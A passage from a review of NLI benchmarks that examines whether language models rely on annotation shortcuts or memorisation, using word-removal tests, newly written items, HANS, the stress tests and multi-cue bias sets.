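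Model size makes little difference to how much performance drops when words are removed. The two OLMo models were trained on the same data, and the larger one scores ten points higher on clean ANLI, but both keep almost the same share of their MNLI performance when nouns are removed.

Grok 4.7, the reasoning model, doesn't follow the pattern. Its retention figures imply that it scored roughly 50% on both datasets with nouns removed. These figures come from raw answers to a small sample, and we can't tell from one model whether reasoning is the cause.

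In the last two columns, five of the six models keep more of their performance on ANLI when the whole premise is missing than when only the nouns are missing from both sentences. On MNLI, all six keep far more without nouns than without the premise. The models therefore seem to rely largely on nouns in the hypothesis when they predict ANLI labels without the premise, perhaps because many hypotheses are about people and places covered in the models' Wikipedia training data. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) reports similar behavior in LLMs, which were more likely to answer "entailment" when they classified the hypothesis as a known fact, even with a random premise.

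The MNLI columns also show that cues in the hypothesis cannot fully explain the results. OLMo 3 32B keeps 39% when given only the complete hypothesis, but 70% when given both sentences without their nouns. Much of that 70% must come from comparing the remaining words in the two sentences, such as "not all" and "every single".

Examples with words removed helped the encoders but not the LLMs. Training RoBERTa on MNLI without nouns raised its accuracy on noun-less items from 72.8% to 77.7%. Five noun-less examples in OLMo's prompt helped no more than five normal ones.

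### Memorisation or shortcuts

An LLM could keep its accuracy on MNLI items with words removed because it has memorised the items or because it uses shortcuts. Accuracy should drop least on items from its training text if it relies on memory, and on items whose hypothesis contains words that help predict the label if it relies on shortcuts.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used three checks for memorisation:

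- Guessing a hidden word: Qwen3.8 filled in one missing content word per item. At first it was right for 56% of MNLI items, but mostly because the word also occurred in the other sentence. When the researchers hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, it was right for 29% on MNLI and 27% to 34% on ANLI.
- Rare words: a model that has seen a text tends to give its least predictable words a higher probability. OLMo 3 32B showed this for the first two rounds of ANLI, but not for MNLI.
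- Exact matches: the search of OLMo's training text for 13-word sequences, which turned up over 70% of the premises from ANLI's first two rounds, found only 21% of MNLI's. MNLI's longer hypotheses were about as rare there as ANLI's.

If anything, the models had seen more of ANLI's source text than MNLI's, yet they kept less of their performance on ANLI. The researchers then compared items whose premise the search had found with the remaining items. They did this for each of the four open models on MNLI and the three ANLI rounds, with five kinds of damage. Seven of these 80 comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference, some in each direction, while chance alone would produce about four. The average difference was under one point.

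This is good evidence against a large effect of having seen the premises, but weaker evidence about memorised answers, because the search covered the training text of OLMo 2, the previous generation, and would miss reformatted copies of a benchmark. RoBERTa, which learned from MNLI's training pairs but not its test pairs, shows the same contrast between the datasets, so a model can produce this contrast without recognising test items.

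### When the function words go

To test the shortcut explanation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis split the items into easy and hard with a simple hypothesis-only classifier, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. The table shows how many more points of centred accuracy the two OLMo models lost on hard MNLI items than on easy ones.

| Damage | OLMo 3 32B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | 7.5 | 4.0 |
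| Words scrambled | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| Premise removed | 18.1 | 17.0 |

Qwen3.8 showed the same pattern, with a gap of only 2.0 points when nouns were removed. When only nouns and verbs remained, all three models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy items. If those items were simply easier in general, the models should have lost less on them under every kind of deletion. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes the function words, including "no" and "not", which are among the strongest cues in MNLI's hypotheses.

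Keeping only nouns and verbs removes adjectives and other adverbs along with the cue words, so it does not isolate the effect of the cue words. OLMo 3 32B retains 38% of its MNLI performance with only nouns and verbs, 55% with nouns, verbs and adjectives, and 59% with nouns, verbs and adverbs. Adverbs, which include "not", help only slightly more than adjectives.

Most of the other LLMs also don't show the pattern on MNLI. Muse Glimmer shows it for only two kinds of damage. Mistral and Grok show no reliable difference, and DeepSeek shows one only when the premise is missing. GPT-4o shows the opposite pattern when nouns are removed, losing 9.2 points more on the easy items. These hosted models may have memorised parts of MNLI, since nobody outside the companies knows what they were trained on, or they may use cues that a simple classifier cannot detect, such as word overlap.

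### The 368 new items

The most direct test uses pairs that no model can have seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia articles and news summaries written after 1 September 2026. Two LLMs outside the study, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote the hypotheses in two styles. They followed MNLI's instructions for the MNLI style, with MNLI pairs as examples. The instructions for the cue-free style ruled out the best-known giveaways, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended label, and the researchers kept a pair only if every label matched the intended one. That left 168 MNLI-style and 148 cue-free pairs, plus 52 made from earlier and later versions of the same Wikipedia sentence.

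The styles differ as intended. A negation word occurs in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones. The hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style set and 41.9% on the cue-free set.

Memorisation cannot help with new items in either style, so if it explained the models' robustness on MNLI, that robustness should disappear on these items. If shortcuts explain it, the models should remain robust on the MNLI-style items and lose some robustness on the cue-free ones. The table gives retention in percent.

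| Model | MNLI style, no nouns | Cue-free, no nouns | MNLI style, only nouns and verbs | Cue-free, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
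| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

All eight LLMs kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the ANLI items when nouns were removed, but all seven tested kept less when only nouns and verbs remained. This reversal matters more than the size of any one gap, because if the MNLI-style items were just simpler or more repetitive, models should keep more accuracy on them in both conditions. Within the MNLI-style set, removing nouns also lowered accuracy by 11 to 28 points less on easy items than on hard ones, and the difference was reliable for seven of the eight models. This time the hosted models and Grok showed the effect too.

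Still, the models keep 37% to 57% on the cue-free items without nouns, well above their 14% to 38% on ANLI, so the familiar cues explain only part of the robustness.

The items have several weaknesses. Most received a label from only one volunteer, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and half the judgments took 21 seconds or less. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer. With so few items, a small gap such as DeepSeek's four points could easily be chance, although the agreement among all eight models is less likely to be.

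Hypotheses written by LLMs also contain cues that reveal the label. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three LLMs the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. A BERT model that saw only the LLMs' hypotheses predicted the label correctly 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the workers' hypotheses. GPT-4 repeated itself far more than the workers had, using "swimming in a pool" over 10,000 times. Even a BERT model trained on the workers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's.

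The MNLI-style items probably exaggerate MNLI's cues in the same way, since the classifier that scored 65.5% on them scores only 54.3% on MNLI. The "cue-free" items are free only of the cues already known from MNLI. They may still contain patterns typical of Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 that a classifier trained on MNLI would not detect.

### A grade for the benchmark or for the model

High retention does not always point to shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also damaged the evidence passages of 1,519 biomedical yes/no questions from BioASQ. A simple classifier cannot predict the answers from the questions alone. Yet five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance with no evidence at all, most likely because they had already learned the biology. Performance here is AUC, the probability that a model rates a random "yes" question as more likely to be "yes" than a random "no"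 question. By the same measure, the models kept 26% to 51% on MNLI without the premise.

The two researchers conclude that these tests measure the benchmark as much as the model. In their view, a model will do well on MNLI if it either understands both sentences or exploits patterns in how the workers wrote, and the score doesn't show which it did. They used one prompt wording per task, so the exact percentages might change with another, but they used the same wording when comparing datasets.

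Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, takes the 2021 results to suggest that BERT relies mainly on surface patterns and statistical cues instead of deeper reasoning about word meanings. He sees LLMs as strong pattern recognisers with a similar weakness. The 2021 paper supports treating the results as evidence about both the datasets and the model, since Talman and colleagues present their test as a way to grade datasets but also say that BERT picks up cues instead of understanding the sentences.

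The word-removal results don't fully support Lappin's reading. A model forced to answer about "The of saving" has to guess, and its guess may not show how it handles the complete sentence. Srikanth and Rudinger's objection to hypothesis-only classifiers applies here too. Better evidence comes from intact items without the usual cues, on which the eight LLMs scored between 93% and 98%. This counts against the idea that LLMs depend on MNLI's cues, but the items were short and clear enough for volunteers to label in seconds, and none of this evidence concerns BERT.

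## Large language models given misleading cues

Prompting the LLMs with items from HANS and the stress tests is one way to find out how they respond when a cue points to the wrong label. Their high scores on new items without cues do not measure this.

### Six shortcuts in 2024

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight LLMs on six challenge sets, which they call Shortcut Suite. Three of the sets are samples from HANS, one for each heuristic. The other three alter 3,000 MNLI pairs in ways meant to leave the label unchanged.

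| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer." | "The actor encouraged the lawyer." |
| Subsequence | "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers." | "The professor recommended the bankers." |
| Constituent | "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited." | "The student waited." |
| Negation | "They are all quotations from the Old Testament Book of Aunt Ruth." | "… quotations from the Old Testament and green is not red." |
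| Position | "'Wait here,' I was ordered", with "red is red" five times before or after it | "He told me to come with him." |
| Style | "And Severn said unto him, Thou and thy friends are not welcome here" | "Severn said the people were not welcome there." |

In the first three rows, the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. In the position set, the repeated phrase can also appear in the hypothesis. For the style set, a program rewrote the premises in biblical English.

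The next table gives accuracy with no solved examples in the prompt. The three HANS columns cover only the non-entailed pairs.

| Model | MNLI | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Negation | Position | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 54.3 | 67.4 | 70.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 76.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 53.1 | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 52.7 |
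| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.4 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 38.1 | 40.5 | 43.0 |

GPT-4 was not misled by reordered words, as BERT had been, and it also correctly labelled 97% of the lexical-overlap pairs in which the premise entails the hypothesis. Mistral 7B recognised only 49% to 58% of the entailed pairs in HANS, despite also appearing robust on that test set. Its average accuracy over entailed and non-entailed pairs was no higher than Gemini Pro's on any heuristic.

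GPT-4 lost 31 points on the negation set, close to the 29 that a fine-tuned BERT-large lost on the original negation test. It also answered "contradiction" more often, as it would if it took "not" as a cue. Some of the loss may come from incorrect labels. Two of the six added phrases, "nothing comes from nothing" and "history never change", are not tautologies, so a premise that entails the original hypothesis need not entail the longer one. These phrases affect about a third of the entailed items, or 11% of the set, which leaves at least 20 points of GPT-4's loss unexplained.

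### Model size and written reasoning

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger LLMs rely more on shortcuts. Their clearest case is Llama 2 with three solved MNLI examples in the prompt. On non-entailed overlap pairs, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 75.3%, the 13-billion version 48.5%, and the 70-billion version only 3.6%, because it answered "entailment" almost every time. But without the examples, the 70-billion version did best of the three on the subsequence and constituent pairs, and the 13-billion version did worst. The examples therefore seem to matter at least as much as size.

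Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised many scores. GPT-4 became more accurate on constituent pairs, improving from 80% to 94% on the non-entailed ones and staying at about 96% on the entailed ones, but it fell from 73.5% to 61.3% on non-entailed subsequence pairs. Llama 2 13B gained 41 points on non-entailed constituent pairs, an improvement that Yuan and colleagues highlight, but lost 42 on the entailed ones. Its average across the two went from 48.4% to 47.8%, so it was answering "entailment" less often without becoming more accurate overall.

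A model's written reasoning can also rely on the shortcut. For the item about the manager and the professor, Gemini Pro wrote that the two statements are "syntactically identical" and concluded that the first entails the second.

Yuan and colleagues also used an NLI model to check each piece of reasoning for internal contradictions, and GPT-4's reasoning passed for only 35% of MNLI items. This measure is doubtful because a good explanation of a contradiction usually restates both sentences, which the checker would then flag as contradictory.

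### Several cues at once

Sun, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* that newer LLMs resist single cues better but fail when several cues favour the same wrong label. To find suitable cues, they gave GPT-5.1 sets of items in which the three labels were equally common and counted how often it chose each label. A model that always answered correctly would choose each one a third of the time.

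| Cue | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis much shorter than premise | 39.4% | 25.2% | 35.4% |
| Word such as "might" or "probably" | 39.5% | 25.8% | 34.7% |
| High word overlap | 43.1% | 21.4% | 35.4% |
| High similarity in meaning | 40.7% | 24.0% | 35.2% |
| A man in a mostly male occupation | 58.9% | 6.3% | 34.8% |

The extra "entailment" answers replace "neutral" ones. A general tendency not to answer "neutral" could explain part of this, but GPT-5.1 answered "neutral" 44% of the time when the two sentences were dissimilar in meaning, so the cues seem to have some effect.

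Sun and colleagues then built MB-Ben, a set of 6,000 items that each contain all five cues, and a second set of 6,000 items with three of the five chosen at random. The templates combine a gender-neutral name, a mostly male occupation, a word like "might" and one of 200 pairs of verb phrases. GPT-4o wrote the phrases, and three of the researchers checked them.

In one neutral item, Alex is a constable who patrols the city to record its architecture, and the hypothesis begins "He probably patrols the entire city". The label is neutral because Alex could be a woman. In entailment and contradiction items, the premise uses "he" for the person.

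The table gives accuracy when the models answer directly and when they reason first.

| Model | Three cues, direct | Three cues, reasoning | Five cues, direct | Five cues, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 59.1% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

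(For Qwen3 with three cues and no reasoning, the paper also gives 68.6%.)

Sun and colleagues see a cascading effect, in which each added cue makes the wrong answer more likely. Another possible explanation is that the neutral items are ambiguous. Most readers would take "he" in the hypothesis to mean Alex, since nobody else is in the scene, and on that reading the hypothesis follows. A model that read the pronoun this way and made no other mistakes would score 67%. If Claude Opus 4.7 read it this way, its score of 63.4% would correspond to about 95% accuracy on the entailments and contradictions. The ambiguity would also explain why reasoning helped so little with five cues, because more reasoning does not reveal which reading the label is based on.

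The pronoun cannot be the only problem, because the models also made more errors on contradictions than on entailments. But it makes the comparison between three and five cues hard to interpret. Every item in the five-cue set has the occupation cue, which had by far the strongest effect on GPT-5.1's answers, while a random choice of three cues would include it only 60% of the time. A fairer test would keep the occupation cue fixed and add the other cues one by one.

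Sun and colleagues also tested opposing cues, using natural SNLI pairs with similar meanings but few shared words. Gemma 3 27B scored 74.3% on these, compared with 73.6% on pairs with only the similarity cue and 71.5% on pairs with only low overlap. The 0.7-point difference between the first two scores could be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that opposing cues cancel out.

### Fine-tuning an LLM on SNLI

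Fine-tuning on SNLI or MNLI exposes LLMs directly to the habits of the people who wrote the examples in those datasets. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) reports earlier work finding that GPT-3 did about as well as RoBERTa on HANS after both were trained on MNLI, although GPT-3 is hundreds of times larger.

In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of fine-tuning LLMs on 10,000 SNLI items. They tested the models on 11 other test sets, divided into harder ones, including ANLI, and easier ones, including MNLI.

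| Model | SNLI | Harder tests | Easier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 85.0% → 92.5% | 64.8% → 59.6% | 83.0% → 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.4% → 92.6% | 76.9% → 65.9% | 79.2% → 81.4% |

With SNLI as the challenge set, this resembles Outcome 3 of the inoculation scheme. It does not prove that the models learned shortcuts, because they may also have learned SNLI's conventions, such as assuming that both sentences describe the same scene. The models still scored well above encoders on the harder tests, where DeBERTa-large, trained on all of SNLI, averaged 48.4%.

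Stacey and colleagues then replaced up to 500 training items per label and kept the total at 10,000. They tried several kinds of replacement:

- items that the fine-tuned model had labelled wrongly
- items that the LLM itself had rated as difficult
- items on which the fine-tuned model was most uncertain, measured by the entropy −Σ *pⱼ* log *pⱼ* of its label probabilities, which is 1.10 for three equal probabilities and 0.39 for 90%, 5% and 5%
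- three hypotheses for the same premise joined into one, which is a contradiction if any part is, otherwise neutral if any part is, and otherwise an entailment
- new items written by the LLM, either short and simple or with longer premises and hypotheses that depend on several parts of them

The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini. The last column comes from one researcher's reading of 50 items of each kind.

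| Replacement items | Harder tests | Easier tests | Doubtful labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 79.6% | 4% |
| Wrongly labelled by the model | 59.4% | 78.6% | 54% |
| Rated as difficult | 60.5% | 79.9% | 16% |
| Uncertain | 61.1% | 80.3% | 24% |
| Joined hypotheses | 60.8% | 78.9% | – |
| Generated, short and simple | 58.8% | 83.3% | 4% |
| Generated, long and complex | 60.9% | 82.2% | 12% |

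Choosing uncertain items recovered 28% of GPT-4o mini's loss on the harder tests. Five training runs were too few to establish this gain, but it was statistically reliable across 20 runs. The short generated items recovered all of the loss on the easier tests but slightly worsened performance on the harder ones. The long generated items recovered about a quarter of Gemini 2.0 Flash's loss on the harder tests, but did not help a third model, Command R, on those tests.

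The items that the model had misclassified are the most similar to the exceptions that helped encoders, but they did not help here. Stacey and colleagues attribute this to the items' labels, more than half of which appeared to be wrong. When a strong model disagrees with a crowdsourced label, the label is often wrong, so using a model's errors to find hard examples works less well as models improve.

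These gains are much smaller than the 43 points that BERT gained on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs from 405 swapped sentences. But those sentences targeted one known weakness. Stacey and colleagues used no examples from the tests they wanted to improve and did not target any single shortcut, so their gains are less likely to reflect a new pattern learned from a challenge set.

### Examples and explanations in the prompt

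Putting solved challenge items in the prompt is a substitute for inoculation that takes less compute, because the model's weights stay the same. Yuan and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The HANS figures in the table are averages of the scores on entailed and non-entailed pairs.

| Examples in the prompt | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Negation | Position | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
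| None | 76.7% | 58.5% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 43.3% | 51.5% |
| From MNLI | 66.0% | 57.3% | 53.0% | 50.0% | 47.8% | 49.5% |
| From the same challenge set | 88.3% | 69.0% | 58.7% | 46.0% | 54.6% | 55.7% |

The challenge examples lowered accuracy on the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs by 2 and 5 points, but raised it by much more on the entailed pairs. Yuan and colleagues judge the challenge examples to be worse than no examples, but by these averages they helped on all six sets. The usual doubt about inoculation remains, since the examples and the HANS test items came from the same templates. The experiment also does not show whether challenge examples would lower accuracy on ordinary MNLI items.

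Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, used prompts for HANS and the stress tests that contained eight solved SNLI items and no challenge examples. The items took one of three forms: with the label only, with an explanation of the correct label, or with an explanation for every label, including the wrong ones. GPT-4o wrote the explanations. In the third form, the model must also generate an argument for each label on the new item and then choose the label with the most valid reasoning.

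| Model | HANS: label only | HANS: one explanation | HANS: every label | Stress tests: label only | Stress tests: one explanation | Stress tests: every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 86.4% | 88.9% | 78.3% | 81.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 84.3% | 83.4% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1% | 78.3% | 85.4% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.0% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 74.3% | 78.2% | 80.2% |
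| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 74.7% | 78.5% | 81.7% | 66.0% | 67.4% | 68.1% |

Explaining every label improved all five models' scores on both tests, though the HANS gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are within the variation between samples. The HANS scores combine entailed and non-entailed pairs, so some of the larger gains could come from the models answering "entailment" less often.

Four of the five models lost accuracy on ordinary SNLI items, with drops ranging from less than a point for GPT-4o to seven points for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

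It is also unclear how much models learn from the explained examples. On ANLI, Honda and Oka found that telling GPT-4o to think step by step worked about as well as giving it one explanation per example. Explaining every label in the examples added roughly two points. Telling GPT-4o to consider every label, without examples of how to do so, gave no such gain because it often did not follow the instruction.

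A prompt can also raise a HANS score for the wrong reason. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI from the text alone. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised the HANS score to 87% but lowered the MNLI score to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences in wording, which pushed GPT-4o towards rejecting entailment. This helps on HANS, where the two sentences always look alike.

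### Which tests still separate strong models

MNLI no longer distinguishes between strong models, and neither does the simplest part of HANS, since GPT-4 had nearly solved the overlap pairs by 2024. HANS as a whole still distinguishes between them. The table combines results for GPT-4o with Sun and colleagues' results for three open models. The GPT-4o examples come from SNLI, and the others come from MNLI.

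| Model | HANS, no examples | HANS, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.2% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 69.9% |

Even the smallest of these beats the 52% that BERT-base scored in 2026 after training on MNLI. But Qwen3-235B, answering without reasoning, only roughly matches a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and the crowdworkers, and scores far below the linguists' 97%.

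Memorisation of test items is unlikely to explain the LLMs' scores. Madaan and colleagues searched the pretraining text of two models for eight-token sequences from HANS and found almost none, though many HANS sentences are too short for this search to detect.

Models differ less on HANS when they consider each label before answering. In Honda and Oka's results, the gap between the best and worst models fell from 15 points to 7, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were nearly tied with every kind of prompt. On the stress tests, the gap stayed at about 18 points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro kept a lead of two to six points over GPT-4o. The stress tests therefore separated these models better than HANS did, but their results are combined into a single score, so it is unclear whether negation, numbers or misspellings made the difference. Nobody appears to have published HANS or stress-test scores for the strongest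 public models of late 2026.
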